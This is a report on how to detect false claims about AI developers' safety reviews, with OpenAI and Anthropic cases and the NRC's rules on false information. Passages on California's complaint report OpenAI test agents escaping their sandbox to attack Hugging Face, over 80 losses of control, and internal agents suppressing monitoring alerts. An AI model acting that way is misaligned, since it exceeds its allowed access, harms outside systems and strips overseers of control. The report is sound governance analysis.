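# Detecting false claims about internal safety reviews at AI developers

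## What a safety review is and how a claim about one can be false

In a safety review, an AI developer tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour and decides whether, and on what conditions, people may use it. The large developers review their own models under rules they wrote themselves. They publish these rules in a safety framework, a policy that sets out which tests and safeguards apply at each level of risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since used such frameworks as a foundation for regulation, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. When a model launches, the developer usually also publishes a system card, which describes the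 model's tests and safeguards.

A company executive may tell the board that a model passed its safety review, a sales team may tell a hospital the same, and a spokesperson may tell a reporter that a new feature did not need a review. Statements like these can be false in several ways, depending on which step of the review they misdescribe.

### From frozen model to release

OpenAI's procedure is a useful example because its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns responsibility for most steps. Before any testing, someone has to decide whether the model needs a review. OpenAI's rule covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards documentation does not address. (A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon.) This includes every frontier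 model meant for outside release, agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance, and older models if the company significantly changes their conditions of use, for instance by releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Slimmed-down or fine-tuned copies of a model already judged to fall below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, decides. Anyone who decides that no review is needed ought to leave a dated note of who made the decision, for which model and under which clause, but this step is easy to skip because no further work depends on the note.

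If a review goes ahead, the developer freezes a version of the model so that the tests and the decision apply to the same model. The record of this step is an identifier for those exact weights, together with the settings and filters around them. However, OpenAI measures what a determined attacker could extract by testing a version that almost never refuses a request, and this may not be the version users will get. The file therefore has to show how the tested model relates to the released one.

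OpenAI then runs automated evaluations, setting beforehand the score on each that would indicate the model has crossed a threshold. It can add "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model. These tests should leave raw outputs and logs, with the date and model version of every run, including runs that went badly and were then repeated. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report describes the possible routes to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, what risk remains and where the information is weak.

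The Safety Advisory Group reads both. It can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that more research is needed. On safeguards, it can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the protections insufficient and propose others. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can make it without the group's participation. A board committee can review that decision, and the board may reverse it. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning. A complete file would hold leadership's decision as a separate document, because the group only makes recommendations and "the Safety Advisory Group approved it" is imprecise even when said in good faith.

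Approval often comes with conditions, such as limiting access to vetted customers. Each condition should leave proof that it was in force on the day of release and afterwards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires the company to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and the foreseeable circumstances in which that justification may stop holding. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European law. The release itself leaves a deployment log, with the version and the time, and usually a system card.

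Safety reviews now matter before internal use and during training, as well as before public release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review that precedes internal use. It also covers Model 2, an unreleased system that had not gone through the full set of pre-deployment tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

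A later version of a model may need a new review. For models under the EU AI Act, OpenAI has committed to updating its report if further training materially changes what the model can do, if new integrations raise the risk, or if a serious incident occurs. New evidence can also change a model's status when the model has not changed. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that the forthcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the threshold, so an accurate August statement about its status was out of date in September.

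Safety frameworks also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework that same August. Anthropic put five successive versions of its own framework into effect between February 24 and July 8. A review file therefore needs to include both the framework version and the model version.

Anthropic also organises the work differently. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report covering many models every three to six months. In-house experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. They then send it, with the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. A new model gets its own risk analysis if it is significantly more capable than those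 the company has already analysed publicly. At Anthropic, "reviewed" can therefore mean that a model belonged to a group the company assessed as of a certain date.

### Who hears the claim and what they can check

Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the people who carry out a safety framework and practically everyone else, including senior managers, the board and most employees.

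Colleagues are the best placed of these to spot a false claim. Staff at OpenAI may ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though access to very sensitive material is limited. Anthropic gives at least 200 employees the unredacted Risk Report and gives the rest of its regular-clearance staff a lightly redacted one. An engineer who knows which version went live can notice if the report describes a different one.

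Directors receive what management sends them. They can demand more, and at OpenAI they can overturn a decision, but a director reading alone can check little beyond whether the documents exist and agree with one another. Anthropic's practice of forwarding internal criticism to the board helps because directors would otherwise not see disagreements among the staff.

Public officials can compare a published framework with a published system card, but to learn more they have to ask the developer, unless the law gives them access to files. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, released by the office of US Representative Casar, the signatories asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in certain test environments before July 23. They said the company had not answered this question when it was asked on August 10. They also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who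 was responsible for reading them.

A customer can test the model it buys, but it cannot learn from good results which tests the developer ran. It also usually cannot tell whether the model answering its requests is the one the review body considered. Members of the public can check the system card against the framework for required steps that the card doesn't mention, but they cannot detect an omission that leaves no such gap. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report reassuring on balance, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

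Specialists can be in much the same position. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. A reviewer with that access can test the reasoning but has to take most of the underlying facts on trust.

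### Seven kinds of false claim

The examples below concern an invented developer, Corvane, and its invented model, C5.

1. The review never happened. Corvane's head of product tells the board in March that C5 has passed its safety review. Nobody has run the tests, and the review body has never discussed the model.
2. The review was supposedly not required. A manager tells a customer that C5 Mini is exempt because it is a smaller copy of a harmless older model. Corvane's framework withdraws that exemption when a copy turns out much more capable than expected, and C5 Mini had.
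3. The review body approved part of a package, and someone reported the whole as approved. It cleared C5's chat and image features and postponed a decision on letting customers retrain the model. The chief executive informs the directors that "the C5 release" has approval.
4. The review concerned another version. The review body approved the weights of May 3. Corvane trained the model for two more weeks, released the result under the same name, and printed the May 3 scores in the system card.
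5. Someone left out bad results. C5 failed two of eleven biology tests. The summary for the regulator describes the nine it passed, and every sentence in it is true.
6. The conditions had lapsed. Corvane approved C5 provided that a filter screened all biology questions. In July an engineer switched the filter off to speed up replies, and in September the sales team is still describing C5 as approved.
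7. The company reinterpreted the rule afterwards. Corvane's framework demands outside testing before "any major release", and C5 had none. When a journalist asks, Corvane answers that "major" means a new generation of models, a reading nobody had written down before the launch.

A single statement can belong to more than one of these kinds. The fifth kind differs from ordinary confidentiality because readers aren't told that anything is missing. Anthropic, by contrast, promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in its public reports, so readers can allow for the missing material.

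The seventh kind is the most open to honest dispute, because frameworks do contain unclear sentences. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers one such dispute, about safeguards for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and maintained that it had complied. In these cases, it helps to know when the company first recorded its interpretation. If the responsible body recorded it before the launch, it at least guided the decision. An interpretation that first appears after a complaint is much weaker evidence of what the company thought its rule meant.

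### Error, carelessness and deliberate falsehood

Any of the seven can come about without a lie. Corvane's sales team may have no idea that the filter is off. A person makes an honest error when they believe what they say and have reasonable grounds for it. They are careless when they believe it but have skipped a check that their position called for. A deliberate falsehood requires knowledge, either that the statement is untrue or that what it omits will mislead. (US nuclear rules have their own, more exact definition of deliberate misconduct.)

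Anthropic's biological filters show how an assurance can be wrong with no sign of intent. According to The Next Web's account of the August report, the filters did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a report in which it rated the risk from its models as very low. It did not consider the feedback platforms in that report, and has since changed the rating to low.

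Anthropic searched the old transcripts with a model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from its own teams or from deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Nothing in the account suggests that the people who wrote the February report knew about the gap. It is harder to tell whether they were careless, which depends on whose job it was to confirm that the filters covered every route to the models.

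Smaller lapses are probably more common. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its policy and listed several, including evaluations that finished three days late and tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged the risk minimal and concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. If a spokesperson had said during that year that Anthropic was following its policy exactly, the statement would have been false, but the spokesperson may well have believed it.

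Proving that a statement was false takes different evidence from proving that the speaker meant to deceive. An investigator can show that the statement was wrong by comparing it with the review file. To show that the speaker knew it was wrong, the investigator needs to find out which documents and messages that person had seen before making it. Claims also become more definite as people repeat them within a company. For example, an engineer might say "should be fine", a manager might report this as "cleared", and the chief executive might then say "approved". If someone along the way did lie, it may not have been the person who made the public statement.

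### Whether the review happened and whether it was good enough

Homewood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of review that an outsider might do. A compliance review checks whether the company followed its safety framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, are good enough for the risks.

Much of the published criticism of safety reviews concerns their adequacy. The independent evaluator METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early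 warning threshold. Neither finding implies that Anthropic skipped the assessment or misreported having done it. A developer can run a weak review and describe it honestly.

Whether omitting a testing technique makes a compliance claim false depends on the framework's wording. If the framework requires the technique, omitting it is a breach, and a claim of full compliance is false. If the framework leaves the choice of technique to the testers' judgment, the omission only makes the review weaker. Vague rules therefore leave fewer claims that anyone can prove false. Anthropic now bases its recommendations for the industry on "strong arguments" for safety instead of fixed safety levels, which gives developers more room to adapt but leaves fewer specific requirements to check. The company has also committed to a roughly annual outside review of whether it kept its main procedural promises, but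 the review will not assess "substantive outcomes".

Compliance is nonetheless the easier question for an outsider to settle. An outsider with access to records needs very little knowledge of biology or machine learning to find out whether a review body met on May 3 and which model weights it was reviewing. Public documents and organisation charts are not enough, because they show only how a company intends to govern itself. Homewood and colleagues direct reviewers to internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and code.

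## Disputed claims at AI developers and how they came to light

The five cases below all concern OpenAI, partly because so much of its internal business has become public. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Elon Musk, a co-founder, later sued the company, and former executives and directors testified under oath at the trial in spring 2026. In November 2026 California's attorney general filed a complaint that disclosed some of what OpenAI had told state investigators. A developer that has gone through none of this could have made just as many false statements about its reviews without anyone outside noticing. The cases are therefore better evidence of how such statements surface than of which company makes the most.

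### Three enhancements to GPT-4

In 2022 OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board with Microsoft, its investor and partner. That winter Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the company's next model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, reportedly asked for the documents and found approval for only one. The story comes from Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, who drew on insiders' accounts for a book about OpenAI and published an excerpt in 2025. The same numbers appear in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a short digest of the excerpt, and in *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi.

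If Hagey's account is right, Altman described a package of three features as approved when the joint board had approved only part of it. Toner could check this claim because each feature either had an approval on file or did not. The documents cannot show what Altman believed when he spoke. A subordinate may have told him that all three features had been approved, or he may have mistaken a friendly discussion for a decision.

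Toner made a broader accusation on a podcast in May 2024, when she said that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, according to Fortune (2024). Repeated errors would be harder to excuse than a single one. However, Toner had helped to remove Altman, and her later remarks are not independent confirmation of what she found about GPT-4. Altman testified in 2026 that he disagreed with her assessment of his honesty.

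### The test in India

The dispute over India is about Altman not telling the directors, in many hours of briefing, that Microsoft had launched an early version of ChatGPT there before a mandatory safety review was complete. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in April 2026, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*.

The directors learned of it by accident. An employee stopped Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur who sat on the board, on her way out of the meeting and asked whether she had heard of "the breach" in India. The question suggests that some staff already regarded the launch as a violation. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the New Yorker reporters that it was "kind of completely ignored". Information circulating among researchers had evidently not reached the board.

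Accounts differ on what Microsoft launched and how involved Altman was. Both summaries of Hagey's version describe a test of GPT-4 that lacked the joint board's approval. thezvi writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to go ahead, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* mentions only his failure to tell the directors. Keeping quiet about a partner's breach after hearing of it conceals a problem, but permitting the launch would also mean that Altman bypassed the review.

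Toner's method would not have worked here, because a director cannot ask for the approval papers for a launch she doesn't know about. The omission was probably also material. thezvi argues that the launch may have had permanent effects, because records of how the chatbot behaved under its Sydney persona ended up in later models' training data.

McCauley later testified for Musk's side in a video deposition. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Altman rejected both her assessment and Toner's.

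### The disputed legal exemption

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. In a video deposition that the court in Oakland played on May 6, 2026, she testified that Sam Altman had told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, 2026).

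Murati had checked the claim at the time with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer. She testified that Kwon's account did not match Altman's, and that as a precaution she sent the model to the safety board anyway.

The episode had already appeared in Hagey's reporting, which identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. In thezvi's summary, the company's top lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, also included the episode among dozens of examples of alleged dishonesty he collected before the board dismissed Altman. Screenshots from Murati's Slack account backed up much of that collection, so her testimony rests on more than her memory of events over two years earlier.

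Murati's testimony is nonetheless stronger evidence that two accounts conflicted than that Altman lied. She did not hear what Kwon had said to Altman, a limit reflected in the examining lawyer's phrase "as you understand it". Kwon might have given Altman a tentative opinion that Altman repeated as a firm one, or the two men might have been talking about different questions. Murati's wider testimony makes these innocent explanations somewhat less likely. She was concerned that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). When counsel asked whether she had found him candid and truthful by the fall of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "not always", according to a reporter's post quoted in Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO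 Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026).

Murati has an interest in the dispute because she now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor of OpenAI. She described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related" and objected to the board's decision to fire him, which she said had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judged that the records she produced "mostly confuse her own story". However, because Murati thought the dismissal was a mistake, she had less reason to invent grounds for it.

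It is also unclear whether the model skipped its review. Murati says it did not, but Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, contended at trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required, according to Piedmont Exedra. In thezvi's summary of Hagey, the model also bypassed the board, a decision the blogger calls "not crazy" in itself. Peters does not name the model in Murati's testimony, so the accounts may concern different models, or someone may have garbled the story. The safety board's dated record for GPT-4 Turbo would settle the point. If Murati's version is correct, the false statement did no damage because she did not rely on it.

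Molo put his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed that Molo's version was true, and it was not his role to establish that.

### The dismissal, the inquiry and the trial

OpenAI's directors believed they had caught their chief executive, Altman, in several false statements, but they could make little use of the evidence. According to thezvi, Sutskever feared Altman enough to send the evidence he had collected as disappearing messages. After voting to remove Altman, the directors said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. thezvi attributes this largely to a wish to protect Murati, who had given them much of their information. They didn't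 explain their reasons even to Murati when they asked her to become interim chief executive.

The directors lost the company's support because they stayed silent. At one meeting, Murati and other executives told them to explain the dismissal or resign within 30 minutes, or the executive team would quit. Nearly all employees, including Murati and Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned, and the board reversed its decision.

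The law firm WilmerHale investigated the events afterwards. In thezvi's paraphrase, the inquiry concluded by "finding no wrongdoing anywhere", and Altman rejoined the board with three new directors. Drawing on the New Yorker article, thezvi later wrote that the inquiry was limited to narrow questions of possible criminality. The inquiry produced no published report. Altman told the magazine he believed that all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received oral briefings, but a person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said that continuing questions about the inquiry's integrity could require another investigation.

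The inquiry is weak evidence either way. Even if it found that nobody committed a crime, Altman could still have given the directors a wrong count of approved features. Without a written report, outsiders cannot tell whether the investigators looked at the GPT-4 approvals or what they made of Kwon's account.

Altman gave his fullest public reply when Molo cross-examined him on May 12, 2026. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I think so", and later that he believed himself to be an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Molo named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. He refused to concede that the old board had dismissed him for lying and attributed the episode to miscommunication and a breakdown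 in trust. This general denial of dishonesty doesn't explain how he came to tell the directors that three features had approval, or what Kwon had told him.

The trial was poorly suited to resolving such details. Musk sought tens of billions of dollars, the reversal of OpenAI's for-profit conversion and Altman's removal. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The central question in *Musk v. Altman* was whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, which a court could answer without deciding who was right about the legal department.

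The New Yorker reporters had also seen two sets of documents on Altman's conduct, one from Sutskever and one from Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. They wrote that neither contained a "smoking gun". What they found was an accumulation of alleged deceptions, each of which a reader might shrug off on its own. Three incidents in their article, as thezvi quotes it, bear on how people come to accept or challenge a claim of approval:

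- When news broke in February 2024 of Altman's plan for a chip venture worth trillions of dollars, he insisted at an internal meeting that safety teams had been "looped in". Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on the control of future AI systems, sent him a message urging him not to suggest falsely that the effort had approval. Altman's phrase could have been true if someone had merely told the safety teams about the plan.
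- Amodei had made OpenAI's promise to merge with and assist another developer, under certain conditions, his top safety demand in negotiations with Microsoft. He then found a clause that let Microsoft block mergers. Altman denied that the clause existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him from the contract. Altman says he does not remember this.
- Holden Karnofsky, then a director, voted against a new corporate structure, according to notes from the time. The minutes record an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining, and it supplied the minutes as proof.

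The parties in the Karnofsky dispute disagree about the official record itself. Minutes recording that a review body approved a model could be disputed in the same way if a member's own notes contradicted them.

### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

By early 2026 the dispute had shifted from OpenAI executives' private statements to what the company published. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework, meaning OpenAI considered it capable enough to potentially facilitate significant cyber harm. A spokesperson said the model had "completed our full testing and governance process" and that OpenAI was confident it complied with the law, including a California statute that forbids misleading statements about compliance with a published framework.

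The Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagreed after looking at the framework's requirements. Nolan reported that the framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. An outsider could make this accusation without a leak because the framework and the system card were both public.

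OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for models that combine high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work unaided for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that the company had tried to clarify the ambiguous wording in the system card.

One of the two disagreements is about what the rule means. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI seemed to be claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

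The other disagreement is over whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new one lacked the ability. Even if OpenAI interprets its rule correctly, it may therefore have been wrong to conclude that the rule did not apply.

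OpenAI has a partial defence because it published its interpretation with the model, before the Midas Project's accusation became news. But anyone relying on the framework the day before the launch would have had no notice of that interpretation. A dated note from the Safety Advisory Group would be better evidence. The spokesperson's reference to the group's judgment suggests the group at least considered the autonomy question.

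OpenAI's statement that the model went through the full process can be true even if the Midas Project is right about the safeguards, because a review body can complete every step and still misapply a rule. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny to Nolan that it was investigating. A proven violation could cost the company millions of dollars.

### California's complaint about monitoring and secure testing

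On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a different set of assurances. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company had repeatedly told users and the public that it monitored its models robustly, and had also said that it tested them in secure research environments, or sandboxes, strong enough to keep a model from breaking out and causing damage. These claims concern the safeguards surrounding a review and cover every model the company tests. Bonta calls them misleading under California's law on unfair business practices.

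His main evidence is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment, reached the public internet and broke into the platform's systems. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted report on the complaint, gives the state's figures. About 1,200 agents used a message board, and about 700 of them went on to join the attack, which lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 actions.

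Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED. According to Bonta, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

That delay is strong evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was poor at the time, because a company constantly watching its tests should not need a stranger to report that hundreds of its agents have escaped. But the delay also helps OpenAI, because it suggests that its leaders did not know about the escape while it was happening. To show that they knew their assurances were false, the state needs evidence from before July. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards during experiments with models it knew to be unpredictable. He also alleges that in the preceding weeks it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had left the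 test environment. That phrase covers both ignoring a known warning and failing to notice one, which are different degrees of fault.

The state's case also compares conduct with published policy, as the Midas Project's did. Headwaters Wire reports an allegation that OpenAI never implemented the continuous, robust monitoring its framework calls for. That allegation may be easier to prove than a general claim of deception, because a court can compare the framework with the systems that were running.

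Bonta says the attack was not isolated. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He lists unauthorised access to code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The count does not measure how serious the typical incident was, because one agent briefly straying outside its limits and a break-in by hundreds could each count as a loss of control.

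The state has struggled to get the details that would answer this. It served an investigative subpoena on September 30 and says OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". According to the complaint, OpenAI has answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications describing selected incidents. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

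OpenAI disputes this picture. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a statement, OpenAI also listed its steps since July: a detailed technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and a framework for disclosing further cases (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). These steps count in its favour as a response to the attack, but neither they nor Pusateri's point about other labs shows whether OpenAI's earlier descriptions of its monitoring and sandboxes were accurate.

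The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for facts a plaintiff has not yet proved. It asks for a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation.

### Where the contradicting evidence came from

Evidence from outside the company's regular reporting to its board or the public undermined each of these claims. Toner asked for the documents behind a statement, and Murati asked the lawyer whose opinion Altman had cited. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's published rule with its published account of the model, and Hugging Face found intruders on its own servers. In every case, the person making the claim did not control the evidence or could no longer change it.

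Specific claims were also easier to check. Altman's reported statement to Murati named its source, so she could check with that source. If he had said only that the model did not need a review, she would have had to find out who had decided this and why. Toner had a definite number of features to look up. The phrase "looped in" was too vague for Leike to disprove easily. People who receive an assurance can make it easier to check by asking who decided, on what date and about which version.

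The India test is the hardest case to learn from, because there was no statement to check and it was discovered only because one employee chose to speak to a director. Rank helped Toner and Murati, since a director can demand documents and a chief technology officer can question the general counsel. A junior engineer who doubts an approval may have no safe way to do either.

Insiders' findings also took a long time to become public. The press reported the Midas Project's accusation within about a week of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, but Hagey's account of the GPT-4 approvals appeared more than two years after Altman spoke to the directors, and Murati testified a year after that. During those years, customers and officials could not take into account what the directors knew.

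Developers also disclose some failures themselves. Anthropic's own reports revealed the gap in its biological filters and its late evaluations. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cited that disclosure in his suit the following month, along with the company's admission of more than 80 losses of control. Such disclosures give outsiders facts they would struggle to get otherwise, but a developer whose reports are quoted against it in court may volunteer less.

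## The nuclear rule on false information and personal liability

Nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for checking what Sam Altman told the company's directors about its safety reviews. In the American nuclear industry, people who lie about safety to their employer or to the government can be punished by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and other civilian uses of radioactive material. NRC rules require companies to provide accurate information, whatever their intentions (Section 50.9 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations), but make individuals liable only for what they do knowingly (Section 50.5).

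### The company's duty to be accurate

The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* gives the text of Section 50.9. The rule covers everything a licensee or licence applicant provides to the Commission, as well as any information that the law, an order or a licence condition requires the company to keep. All of it must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A false entry in a required maintenance log is therefore a violation even if no inspector ever reads it.

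The section doesn't mention intent. A company breaks the rule even if a careful employee copies a wrong figure into a report in good faith, provided the figure is material.

Information is material if it could influence the receiving agency's decision. The agency does not have to show that it was misled. The NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct by Unlicensed Persons* (1998) cites the case of Randall Orem, which the Commission decided in 1993. A consultant had supplied inaccurate information for a licence application, and the Commission found it material because it concerned the status of the facility, which bore on whether to grant the licence. A misspelt street name in the same application would probably not have been material.

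The NRC judges a statement's accuracy as of the time it was made. Under the enforcement policy it described in 1998, it does not cite a company whose submission was accurate when made but turned out to be wrong because of new information or better technology. Under this approach, OpenAI would not have been cited for its August 2026 statement about its model Astra, which later tests superseded.

Section 50.9 also requires a company to volunteer some information. If a licensee identifies something with a significant implication for public health and safety, or for national security, it must notify the NRC's regional office within two working days. It violates this requirement only if it recognises that information is significant and fails to report it. A company that never analyses a worrying result has nothing to report under this clause, though it may be breaking other rules.

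### What makes an individual liable

Section 50.5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Deliberate misconduct*, applies to licensees, applicants and their employees. It also applies to contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, consultants and their staff if they knowingly provide goods or services related to the licensee's regulated work. A technician at a testing laboratory can be liable even if she has never visited a nuclear plant and holds no NRC licence.

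The section prohibits deliberate misconduct that puts a licensee or applicant in violation of an NRC requirement. Misconduct is deliberate if a person intentionally acts, or fails to act, knowing either that this would cause such a violation or that it breaks a procedure, instruction, contract, purchase order or policy of the licensee or a contractor. The second test is useful because few workers know the federal regulations in detail. If a mechanic knowingly skips a step in the plant's own test procedure, and this puts the plant in breach of its licence, he can be liable under the section's wording even if he did not know about the licence condition.

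The rule also covers misconduct that would have caused a violation "if not detected". If a welder signs for an inspection he never made and a supervisor notices before the plant restarts, the welder cannot argue that no violation occurred. The original rule said "but for detection". The NRC changed the phrase in 1998 to make the sentence easier to read and did not intend to change its meaning.

Section 50.5 separately prohibits anyone it covers from deliberately submitting information they know is incomplete or inaccurate in some respect material to the NRC. The word "incomplete" would cover a summary like the one in which Corvane, the invented AI developer, left out two failed biology tests.

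The rule covers false information given to the NRC, a licensee, an applicant, or any of their contractors or subcontractors. In a large organisation, the person who knows the truth often isn't the person who writes to the regulator. An engineer may give a false result to a manager, who passes it to the licensing department, which sends it to the NRC in good faith. If the rule covered only lies told directly to the NRC, the engineer would not be liable under it. The information must still be material to the NRC, so the rule doesn't cover a contractor who lies to a power company about something with no bearing on NRC decisions.

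The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, objected that this part of the rule allowed the NRC to punish someone when no violation had occurred or would have occurred. The NRC agreed that it did, but argued that a person who knowingly gives false information on a matter material to nuclear regulation is a safety concern whether or not the falsehood leads to a violation.

The Commission has said that "conscientious people" need not fear personal liability for errors made in good faith, or even for negligence. People can also submit information they openly describe as incomplete, if it is the best available and they correct it later.

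### Why the NRC went after individuals

Until 1991 the NRC could issue orders only to licensees. It could make a power company remove an employee for wilful misconduct, but the employee could then find another nuclear job without the NRC knowing about it or the new employer knowing about the misconduct. According to the NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014), the Commission was also concerned that wilful acts by contractors, vendors and their employees had put licensees in violation. In April 1990 it proposed a rule to cover unlicensed people and a change that would let it issue orders to them directly.

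The 1990 draft would have punished knowing misconduct and also "careless disregard", which the NRC described as reckless disregard of, or callous indifference to, one's responsibilities or the consequences of one's actions. Commenters warned that this standard would discourage people from taking nuclear jobs. The NRC dropped it from the final rule of August 1991. It predicted that the narrower rule would cover much the same conduct as the criminal law, but this later proved wrong in the Davis-Besse case.

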